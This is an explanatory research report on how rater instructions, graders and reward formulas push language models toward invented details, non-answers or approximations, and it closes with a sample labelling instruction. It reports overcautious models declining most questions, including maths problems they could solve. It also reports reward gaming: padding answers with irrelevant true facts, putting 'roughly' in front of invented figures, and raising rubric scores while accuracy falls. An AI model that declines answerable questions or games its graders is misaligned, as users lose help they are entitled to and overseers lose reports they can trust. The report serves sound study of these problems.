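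Without search results, the same reward produced far more non-answers. Averaged over four sets of questions, Llama's share of non-answers rose from 14.8% to 48.5%, while its share of correct answers fell slightly, from 32.1% to 31.0%. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a similarly sized model from Alibaba, non-answers rose from 15.9% to 68.5%, and correct answers fell by nearly a fifth, from 22.7% to 18.6%.

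The grader mattered at least as much as the reward. When the researchers replaced the AI model that normally judged the replies with a simple rule-based grader, the trained model declined about 96% of the questions and got almost none right. Such a grader probably rejects many correct answers because of their wording. Raters who suspect every figure they can't confirm make the same kind of mistake, and this result is the best evidence that wrongly rejecting correct answers can make a model decline most questions.

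Training on preference pairs, the kind of data that labelling instructions shape, had much less effect. After direct preference optimisation on a fixed set of pairs, the Llama model gave 50.5% correct answers, 43.7% wrong ones and 5.8% non-answers, close to where it had started. Repeating the process with fresh pairs raised non-answers to 13.0% and cut wrong answers to 29.5% by the third round, but a fourth round undid some of the improvement. Different pairs could have produced a different result.

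### Rewards for longer answers

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, came closer to an actual labelling rule. They gave human raters a question, some source passages and a model's answer of a few sentences. The raters marked any part that was irrelevant, any fact that was incorrect or that the passages didn't support, and any missing information. The researchers trained one reward model for each kind of fault and used all three to train T5-large, a small and now very old model. They then repeated the training with one reward removed at a time:

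| Rewards used | Sentences that pass the factual check | Completeness score | Length (all three = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 73.5% | 0.07 | 95 |
| All three | 82.5% | 0.27 | 100 |
| Without factuality | 64.0% | −0.18 | 77 |
| Without completeness | 79.9% | 0.12 | 92 |
| Without relevance | 77.1% | 0.74 | 176 |

Removing the factuality reward made the answers shorter and less complete, so in this case penalising unsupported claims encouraged detail. The model could easily add true sentences by copying from the passages. The reward also added a fixed amount for each sentence that passed and subtracted the same amount for each one that failed, so an extra sentence raised the expected total whenever it was more likely to pass than fail. An all-or-nothing rule would have discouraged detail.

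The scores in the table come from the same reward models used in training, so they may overstate the trained model's quality. But human raters also found fewer factual errors after training. They judged the new answers more complete than the starting model's in 23.0% of comparisons and less complete in 11.5%, with ties in the rest.

Wu and colleagues also varied the weight on relevance while keeping the weights on factuality and completeness fixed. Doubling the relevance weight from 0.2 to 0.4 made the answers about a third shorter, but the share of sentences that passed the factual check fell from 86% to 76%. The model had begun to answer directly instead of drawing on the passages, and most of the errors that raters marked were in direct answers.

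The same raters also compared whole answers. A reward model trained on these comparisons predicted the raters' choices only 57.2% of the time. The chat model trained with this reward model made fewer factual errors than the starting model, but more than the chat model trained on marked sentences.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, had no passages to offer and no human raters. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write long answers from memory, and used an automatic checker that splits an answer into claims and searches the web for support. A reward for precision, the share of claims that are supported, should favour saying little, because an answer with one correct fact is as precise as an answer with fifty. Chen and colleagues write that rewarding factuality alone did produce much shorter answers. Their published comparison of rewards looks different:

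| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred to the original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

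With precision as the only reward, the total number of claims fell from 45.6 to 40.1, but the number of supported ones rose. The exact formula may be the reason. With $F$ supported claims out of $T$, the precision reward was

$$\frac{F}{T+1}$$

The 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero. It also means that one correct claim earns 0.5, while fifty correct claims earn 0.98. "I don't know" contains no claims and earns 0, so it can never outscore an answer with even one supported claim, and adding the 1 may have removed the incentive to say nothing.

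The model also learned to avoid errors by adding true statements that didn't answer the question. Asked who Leon Wildes was, an early version replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details about his work weren't readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. A reward for detail made this worse. The number of supported claims rose again, but GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the answers to the original model's only 36.9% of the time. Adding a reward for relevance fixed most of the problem.

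An earlier stage of the same project did make answers less detailed. To prepare example answers, Chen and colleagues sampled ten drafts for each question and kept the one with the highest precision, however little it contained. This is close to an invention-first rule. Training on these examples reduced the number of supported claims per answer from 23.5 to 17.5 and raised precision from 45.0% to 55.9%. Chen and colleagues didn't count non-answers separately, so their results support the worry about lost detail but don't settle the one about "I don't know" answers.

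The researchers explain that more factual answers tend to be shorter, because the false statements are gone, and that a model can learn to write shorter answers instead of more accurate ones. To guard against this, they paired only answers whose lengths differed by at most about 10%. A company that collects comparisons under a strict rule against invention would have the same problem unless it also controlled for length.

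### Example answers and prompts

Developers can also teach non-answers by example. Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Alignment for Honesty*, using the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat and 8,000 trivia questions. They sampled ten answers to each question from the model. In their simplest method, if at least one answer was right, they treated the question as known and used a right answer as the training example. Otherwise, the example was an apology for not being able to answer.

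The two measures of caution were over-conservativeness and prudence. Over-conservativeness is the share of questions the original model got right that the new one declines. Prudence is the share of questions neither version got right that the new one declines.

| Version | Over-conservativeness | Prudence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | 0% | 73.7% |
| Prompt only, no training | 12.5% | 33.8% | 64.7% |
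| Apology for unknown questions | 9.9% | 47.7% | 71.3% |
| Same, with stated confidence in known answers | 10.7% | 58.9% | 73.3% |
| Answers and apologies mixed in proportion to success | 15.9% | 67.7% | 68.9% |

Every method made the model decline at least about one in ten of the questions it had previously answered correctly. On a second set of questions, which differed from the training data, the model trained with the last method in the table declined 24.4% of the questions the original model had got right. The version that stated its confidence in words kept nearly all of its original accuracy on both sets. The accuracy measure counts a right answer even if the reply also expresses inability, so hedging doesn't lower the score.

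A model's caution may come from its prompt rather than its training. Yang and colleagues told a model that it was appropriate to apologise if it didn't know the answer. With no additional training, it then declined 12.5% of the questions it could answer, more than after the simplest kind of training. A system prompt, the hidden text that a company puts before every conversation, could easily contain such a sentence.

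### Whether caution spreads to other tasks

In the *TruthRL* experiments, one model learned from examples to answer "I don't know" to factual questions it had failed 256 times in a row. *TruthRL* reports that this model declined to answer 91.3% of a set of school maths problems, although the original model had solved 83.0% of them.

The trivia training seems to have damaged the model's maths, so many of its non-answers in arithmetic may have been justified rather than a habit carried over from trivia. A second model, trained on factual answers with no "I don't know" among them, solved only 16.3% of the same problems. A third model learned from its own written-out reasoning, again with "I don't know" for questions it couldn't answer. It solved 79.5% of the maths problems and declined fewer than 1%, so how the examples were written apparently mattered more than whether they included non-answers.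 The version that earned 0 for a non-answer also did well, solving 84.6% and declining 2.7%.

One reassuring result is that honesty training barely changed GPT-4's ratings of replies to requests for summaries, creative writing and general conversation. In tests by Yang and colleagues, the original model scored 8.62 out of 10 and two honesty-trained versions scored 8.61 and 8.56. The models had learned to decline trivia questions but could still write stories. However, the scores are averages over very different tasks, so they might not reveal whether the stories had fewer names and dates. The training also never penalized made-up details in fiction, whereas a badly drafted labelling rule might.

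Reconstructions are harder to judge, because none of these projects asked a model to rebuild a lost text from a summary. Wu and colleagues' factuality reward model often made mistakes on sentences that restated the passages in more abstract terms instead of copying them. A careful reconstruction consists largely of such sentences. If the reward model tended to mark them as false, training with it would favour a reply that repeats the summary almost word for word.

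### Tests that reward guessing

The tests developers use to compare models can counteract labels that penalise invented details. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models keep inventing details partly because most of these tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Under this scoring, a model that guesses whenever it is unsure will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits it doesn't know.

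"Why Language Models Hallucinate" gives the example of a question that asks for a date, which a bluffer answers with "September 30" rather than "Sometime in autumn". A model that knows only the season has about one chance in ninety of guessing the day. If the test accepts only the exact date, "Sometime in autumn" scores 0, as does declining to answer, so the invented date has the higher expected score.

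This argument is about incentives and doesn't measure how much tests affect any product, but the *TruthRL* figures are consistent with it. When training penalized "I don't know" as heavily as a wrong answer, the model almost entirely stopped saying it.

Kalai and colleagues propose changing how existing tests are scored instead of adding new hallucination tests. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will always make things up*, a test would ask models to answer only above a certain confidence. It would deduct points for wrong answers but not for "I don't know", and would state the penalty in advance.

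Asking a model to hold back when it doesn't know the answer doesn't always work. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

OpenAI's models show that a company can shift this balance. According to The Decoder, GPT-5 mini-thinking admits uncertainty much more often than the older o4-mini. A Stanford mathematician tried the same unsolved problem on OpenAI's models for a year. The earlier models gave wrong answers, while a later one said it could not solve the problem. Neither observation shows which part of the training caused the change, and OpenAI says its methods include human feedback, search tools and separate fact-checking.

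More recent open models still rarely decline a clear question. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five of them, including Google's Gemma 4 31B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, 142 factual questions. Each question had a clear version and one that lacked a key reference, such as "Of which tribe was this chief?" with no chief named.

| Version of the question | Correct | Wrong | Asked for clarification or declined |
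|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 59.9% | 38.5% | 1.7% |
| Reference missing | 31.8% | 34.5% | 33.7% |

Even the 1.7% figure overstates how cautious the models were, because most of those replies were to multiple-choice questions whose options the researchers had left out. About three-quarters of the wrong answers contained no hedge. When a model guessed at the missing reference, it stated its assumption or pointed out the gap only 5.7% of the time.

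These figures don't look like the result of over-strict labelling. However, the researchers told the models to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged both hedges and questions, and they ran the reasoning models at their lowest effort setting. The five models also aren't representative of the leading commercial ones. If a model hardly ever declines, its preference data may have included only light penalties for invented details, or other training may have cancelled the effect of a strict rule.

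The study's written rubric counted a reply that only asked for the missing information as an abstention. Both raters, who had also co-written the study, marked such replies as wrong, and their high agreement hid this departure from the rubric. Sadi and colleagues had to relabel 247 replies. Training on the original labels would have taught a model not to ask for missing information, even though the rubric did not treat asking as wrong.

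### Separating labelling from other causes

Safety training can make a chat model evasive, as can preference data, system prompts and example answers. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, note that teaching a model to refuse harmful requests often makes it also refuse harmless ones. A question about a medicine dose might trigger both this caution and a rule against invented figures.

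Kalai and colleagues show that a model can also be expected to invent some details during its first stage of training, on large amounts of text, before raters play any part. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, they expect the error rate at that stage to be at least the share of facts that appear only once in the text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

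Developers, who have access to the intermediate versions of a model, could separate most of these causes:

| Suspected cause of non-answers | Check | Result that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Remove it and repeat the questions | Non-answers drop at once |
| Example answers | Test the model before it trains on preferences | It already declines too often |
| Safety training | Compare harmless questions on sensitive and neutral topics | Non-answers cluster on sensitive topics |
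| Labelling rule | Relabel the same pairs under another rule and retrain | Non-answers change with the rule |

Only the last check tests the instructions themselves, and it is the most expensive because it needs new judgements as well as new training. Researchers could train two copies of the same chat model, one with each reward model from the experiment proposed earlier. For each copy, they would count right answers, inventions, sound approximations and non-answers separately.

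Test questions should cover more than trivia, because a model that confidently names capital cities could still refuse to estimate how long a ferry crossing takes, return a summary unchanged when asked to expand it, or write a story without naming any characters.

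## Instructions that penalise invention but not approximation

A rater who has to choose between two answers can penalise a made-up date only by rejecting the whole answer. Companies can avoid this by letting raters mark the date itself, score truth and usefulness separately, or say that they couldn't check it. Few researchers have tested these designs on approximate answers, so most of the evidence for them is indirect.

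### Marking the faulty words

*Localizing and Mitigating Errors in Long-form Question Answering* (Sachdeva, Song and colleagues, 2024) introduces HaluQuestQA, a dataset of 698 questions posted on Reddit, each with one answer written by a person and one by GPT-4. Experts in seven fields, from physics to law, highlighted about 1,800 faulty passages and labelled each as a misconception in the question, a factual error, irrelevant material, missing information, or an unhelpful example or reference.

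Experts who marked a factual error had to show that the passage was wrong, preferably with a credible source, so being unable to confirm a claim wasn't enough. To mark something as missing, they had to supply it. Under these rules, an expert could mark "roughly two hours" as false only with evidence that the crossing takes much more or less time, but would mark "I don't know" as missing information.

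Of the factual errors, 42% were phrases, 45% single sentences and 13% longer. Sachdeva and colleagues scored an answer's factuality as the share of its sentences without an error. A ten-sentence page about the islands with one made-up date would score 0.9, but the whole page would fail under the HalluTruthQA guidelines.

The evidence that such marks improve a model is mixed. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, rewards based on marked passages reduced factual errors more than rewards based on whole-answer comparisons. Sachdeva and colleagues trained a feedback model on only the marks for missing information, then had Llama 2 revise answers using its comments. On a separate set of Reddit questions, an automatic grader found errors in 22.9% of the original answers, 10.1% of those revised after a plain request to improve, and 3.8% of those revised with the comments. The plain request alone produced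 more than half of the total reduction.

Many of the experts' explanations contained links, and the feedback model also learned to imitate these without learning to find real sources. It made up web references in about 20% of its test outputs, until the researchers had it write 20 versions and kept the most consistent one.

### Separate scores and how to combine them

Raters can also judge truth and usefulness separately. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes how MultiPref's annotators recorded which answer was more helpful, which was more truthful and which was more harmless, and explained their choices. A rater using this format can record that "I don't know" is as truthful as "roughly two hours" but much less helpful.

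PKU-SafeRLHF, which *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) lists among its datasets, scores replies only on harmlessness and helpfulness. A made-up founding year does no obvious harm and looks helpful, so it might lose points on neither. A truth scale can instead penalise approximation. The one in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) puts mostly correct but imprecise replies in a middle band, so a judge might mark down "roughly two hours" as imprecise even though it's true.

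A third score, for how well the answer's confidence fits the evidence, would protect the estimate. Developers have often reused *UltraFeedback*'s honesty scale for this purpose, with versions in *Controllable Preference Optimization* (2024), *Tulu 3* (2024) and *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026). This reuse doesn't show that the scale works. The scale lists "I guess" and "probably" as signs of uncertainty, so a judge who only looks for such words could give credit to "1 hour 52 minutes, I guess".

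The developer still has to combine the scores. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula for rubrics that contain both desirable and undesirable features:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, which is negative for undesirable features, and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge finds the feature in the answer and 0 otherwise. An answer earns points for avoiding faults as well as for having merits, so even a non-answer earns some points.

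Suppose a rubric gives 3 points for a crossing time and 1 for stating a basis, and subtracts 4 for an invented detail. *V-Rubrics*, a 2026 method for training models on questions about images, instead cancels all the credit for an answer's content if a "pitfall" is confirmed. The table shows the reward under each method.

| Answer | Formula with weights | Veto |
|---|---|---|
| "Roughly two hours, judging by the distance" | 1.00 | 1 |
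| The same answer, if the judge thinks it invented | 0.50 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | 0.50 | 0 |
| "1 hour 52 minutes", if the judge spots the invention | 0.38 | 0 |

With the weights, an estimate that a judge mistakes for an invention ties with "I don't know", and it would lose if the penalty were any heavier. With the veto, a non-answer can't beat an invention or a misjudged estimate, because none of them earns positive credit. The veto is as strict about invention as LLaVA-RLHF's invention-first rule, but it doesn't reward non-answers.

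Negative criteria cover only the faults their writer thought of. In an example from *RubricArmor* (2026), a response correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia, and loses no points because the rubric has no check for the error. *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) attributes 33% of the reward failures it classifies to wrong or unsafe content that no criterion covered. It recommends also checking the whole answer for correctness.

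Developers can also write penalties after seeing what a reward model gets wrong. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), an AI reviewer looks for flaws in the highest-scoring answers and turns them into negative criteria. A flaw qualifies only if it definitely makes the answer worse for the user. A penalty on exact figures would fail this test, because a true exact figure usually makes an answer better.

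### Severity, labels and fiction

Raters can grade a false detail by its consequences, penalising a wrong founding year less than a wrong dose. InstructGPT's exception for slightly less truthful answers outside high-stakes domains was an early version of this. The sample rubric in Mercor's *Writing great instructions*, a guide to writing documents for annotators, uses a simpler test, in which a factual error is minor if it doesn't significantly affect the overall message. Raters can judge this from the answer, without imagining what the user will do next.

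The multi-judge truth scale does not separate harmless fabrications from dangerous falsehoods. Its lowest band includes fabricated data and citations as well as medical and legal misinformation that could cause harm, so a made-up source for a biscuit recipe would score as badly as a false medication dose.

Under a rule that gives credit for labelling estimates, "roughly two hours, judging by the distance" beats a bare "two hours". Whether either beats "I don't know" depends on how much usefulness counts. The closest evidence comes from training on example answers rather than from labelling rules. The model that Yang and colleagues trained to state its confidence kept nearly all of its accuracy.

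Fiction and placeholders need a separate rule because whether a made-up detail is a fault depends on the request. In *CHEEMS*, a project on Chinese reward models, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) wrote additional guidelines for different kinds of prompt. But they also gave their AI judge a set of criteria for language tasks that includes both creativity and accurate information, with no exception for stories. A judge that applied both literally could mark down a story set on a ferry because its timetable was invented.

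### Time to check and permission not to know

CHEEMS used 29 professional annotators, who could check facts with any tools. Each completed about 40 comparisons of three answers in an eight-hour day, or one every 12 minutes. That is enough time to look up a ferry timetable but not to check every claim in a long answer.

A reward model trained on CHEEMS data, which combined human labels with filtered GPT-4o labels, ranked pairs correctly 83 to 86% of the time on the project's own test set. No other reward model exceeded 76%. However, the project's model had an advantage because annotators had labelled the test set under the same guidelines. The researchers also didn't compare annotators with and without tools. The guidelines require annotators to exclude "misleading or unverified information", a phrase that a strict annotator could use to reject an honest estimate.

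A "cannot verify" option means raters don't have to accept or penalise a claim they can't check. Ghafouri and colleagues cite survey research in which adding an "I don't know" option dramatically changed the pattern of answers. This suggests that raters without such an option sometimes choose arbitrarily, but because the research used opinion surveys, it doesn't show how raters would use a "cannot verify" option.

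The "cannot verify" option protects approximate answers only if developers leave out the pairs that depend on an unverified claim. If they count "cannot verify" as a fault, it becomes another penalty for anything that looks invented. But claims about obscure subjects are the hardest to check, so leaving these pairs out can remove the examples of true but obscure facts that reward models need. Developers could send those pairs to specialists instead.

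Models can also get credit for identifying what nobody knows. *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* recommends that medical rubrics reward answers for reporting a lack of evidence. For example, "No trial has compared these two drugs" is more useful to a doctor than "I don't know."

### A sample instruction

A company could combine these designs in a page such as the following:

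1. Read the request first. In a story, an example or a template, count made-up details as faults only if the reader would take them for real.
2. Highlight each claim that you can show to be false and paste in your evidence. If the user supplied or described a text, a detail wrongly attributed to that text counts as false. You have ten minutes to search. If you still can't settle a claim, mark it "cannot verify" and don't hold it against the answer.
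3. Don't highlight a figure just because it is rough. A range is false only if the true value lies outside it. For durations, distances and prices, "roughly" allows 20% either way. On health or safety, every value in a range must be safe to act on.
4. Call a false claim serious if it concerns health, safety, law or money, or if it would change what the user does. Call any other false claim minor.
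5. An answer with a serious false claim loses to an answer without one. Otherwise, choose the answer that helps the user more.
6. If both help equally, choose the one that shows what its claims are based on. A label such as "roughly" earns nothing if the figure is more exact than its basis allows.
7. If your choice depends on a claim that you couldn't verify, skip the pair.

Suppose a user asks, "How long does the ferry between the islands take? I have to catch a bus afterwards." The rater finds a timetable that gives two hours and ten minutes.

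| Place | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Between an hour and a half and two and a half hours, judging by the distance. I haven't seen the timetable." | True and useful, and the user knows to check |
| 2 | "Between an hour and a half and two and a half hours." | True and useful, but gives no sign that it's an estimate |
| 3 | "I don't know." | Contains nothing false, but doesn't help |
| 4 | "1 hour 52 minutes." | False, and the user could miss the bus |

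Most of this order follows from rule 5. Both ranges rank above "I don't know" because they help the user choose a bus, and "I don't know" ranks above the invented figure because that figure could make the user miss one. Rule 3 protects the unlabelled range, and rule 6 places it just below the labelled one.

The order changes with the circumstances. If the rater can't find a timetable, rule 7 removes the three pairs that contain the exact figure and leaves the order of the other three answers unchanged. If the user is only curious, an error of 18 minutes is minor and "1 hour 52 minutes" might beat "I don't know", so the instruction still rewards an invention that happens to be close to the truth. If the user had asked how long to wait between doses of a medicine, and the lower end of the range was too soon, "I don't know" would beat both ranges.

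The exact figure loses all three of its comparisons here, so the company would also need prompts where a true exact answer wins. Otherwise, it could teach a penalty on all exact answers.

### Cost and agreement

The sample instruction takes longer to learn than "choose the more helpful answer", and raters may apply it less consistently. Mercor warns that long workflows are harder for annotators to start, and that tagging errors by type and severity requires more investment in tools. Annotators working at the CHEEMS pace would need 2,000 hours to compare 10,000 sets of three answers.

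Detailed criteria don't guarantee agreement either. When several experts in the HaluQuestQA project judged the same pairs, their agreement on which answer was better averaged 0.36 on Krippendorff's alpha, ranging from 0.01 in physics to 0.59 in law. The researchers didn't test a simpler instruction for comparison, so the length of the guidelines may not have caused the disagreement, and long answers about physics may just be hard to judge.

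High agreement wouldn't justify a rule, since raters can agree on a bad one. A company could limit the extra work for raters by using the full instruction only for pairs that contain an estimate or a non-answer, and a short one for the rest. It could also give some raters the same pair twice to see whether the longer rules make their choices less stable. Mercor recommends recording which version of the instructions applied to each task, which would let the company separate the effect of a new rule from other changes.

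### Labels on invented details

If responses earn credit for labelling a figure as approximate, a model may learn to put "roughly" in front of an exact one, as in "roughly 1 hour 52 minutes". AI judges seem especially likely to accept this. *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* describes loosely worded criteria under which responses earned credit for a passing mention or a hedge.

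Mahmoud and colleagues looked at 53,447 cases in which an AI judge gave credit for a criterion that three stronger judges all rejected. In 33% of them, the criterion required two things and the answer had only one. In another 17%, the answer made the main claim but left out a required reason, contrast or qualification. A criterion such as "gives an estimate and explains its basis" is open to both mistakes, so it should be split in two.

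They also found that training can raise rubric scores while answers get worse. Judges who used the rubrics preferred the trained model, while judges without them preferred the original, and factual correctness fell. Every criterion in their datasets had a positive weight, so the rubrics could reward what an answer included but not penalise false claims. Instructions that give credit for labels without penalising false figures would repeat that design.

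The size of the credit also matters. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3 if it is unlabelled and 1 if it is labelled, and a non-answer earns 0. With a probability $p$ of being right, a plain answer earns $4p-3$ on average and a labelled one earns $2p-1$. The labelled answer does better unless the model is completely certain, so the model should label everything. If a right answer earns only 0.8 when labelled, the labelled answer is worth $1.8p-1$, and the best policy changes:

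| Chance of being right | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Below 56% | Non-answer |
| 56% to 91% | Labelled answer |
| Above 91% | Plain answer |

A small discount is therefore enough to stop models from labelling everything. OpenAI's order of outcomes includes such a discount, since it ranks a confident right answer above a hedged one. Rule 6 of the sample instruction has a similar effect, because it lets a label decide the choice only when two answers are equally helpful.

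The objection still partly holds, because "judging by the distance" is itself an invention if the model doesn't know the distance, and a rater can't see whether it does. Developers can test for this on questions with known answers. If the model's wording suggests 90% confidence but its ranges contain the true value only 40% of the time, readers can't rely on the labels.

### Guessing at consequences

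Harm grading seems to require raters to judge something they can't know, and the InstructGPT team dropped its question about potential harm for that reason. Ghafouri and colleagues report more evidence from a dataset where people rated the harmfulness of requests from 0 to 100. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. Across several pairs of equivalent requests, 16.7% of people's paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

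People were better at telling which of two requests was more harmful. When the requests differed in harmfulness, only 7.9% of the paired ratings put the less harmful one more than 15 points above the other. These raters judged dangerous requests, so the result may not apply to false details. It still suggests that instructions should use a few broad categories rather than a fine scale of harm.

The company can do most of the guessing in advance by listing the subjects on which any false claim is serious, as the sample instruction does. Raters then only have to recognise the subject. For errors on other subjects, they still have to decide whether the error would change what the user does, but the prompt often makes the answer clear, for example when the user mentions a bus.

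None of these answers can replace an experiment. The comparison of two instructions proposed earlier could include this one as another group of raters.

### When to put invention first

Treating invented details as severe errors is better for summaries of medical records. A summary of a patient's file shouldn't contain anything that isn't in the file, and raters can check each claim against it, given time and enough medical knowledge. If the model adds a penicillin allergy, a doctor who reads only the summary can't tell that it was invented, and may choose a worse drug because of it.

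Approximation also has little value in this setting. If the file gives a dose of 7.5 mg, "about 7 mg" is a worse answer without being a more cautious one. If the file doesn't mention a dose, the model can output "not recorded", which is true and useful, instead of guessing or giving no answer. The CHEEMS guidelines make a similar distinction by requiring fidelity to the input specifically for summaries.

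Even here, the rule needs a check for omissions. Leaving a real allergy out of a summary can do as much harm as inventing one, and under a pure invention-first rule, raters would have to prefer an empty page to a complete summary with one wrong date. Raters could first reject any summary that lacks items from a fixed list, such as allergies, current drugs and diagnoses, and then compare the rest on invented details. The same approach suits extracting terms from a contract or quoting from a court decision, where the source is available and readers need its exact content.

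Medical advice is different because there may be no document that contains the right answer. In one clinical case in *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, all three rubric criteria rewarded the same side of a disputed treatment question. An answer that used the diagnostic criteria to argue for the other side scored 0. An invention-first rule could also penalise a well-founded judgement that a rater doesn't recognise, so a company shouldn't apply it to every question that mentions a patient.
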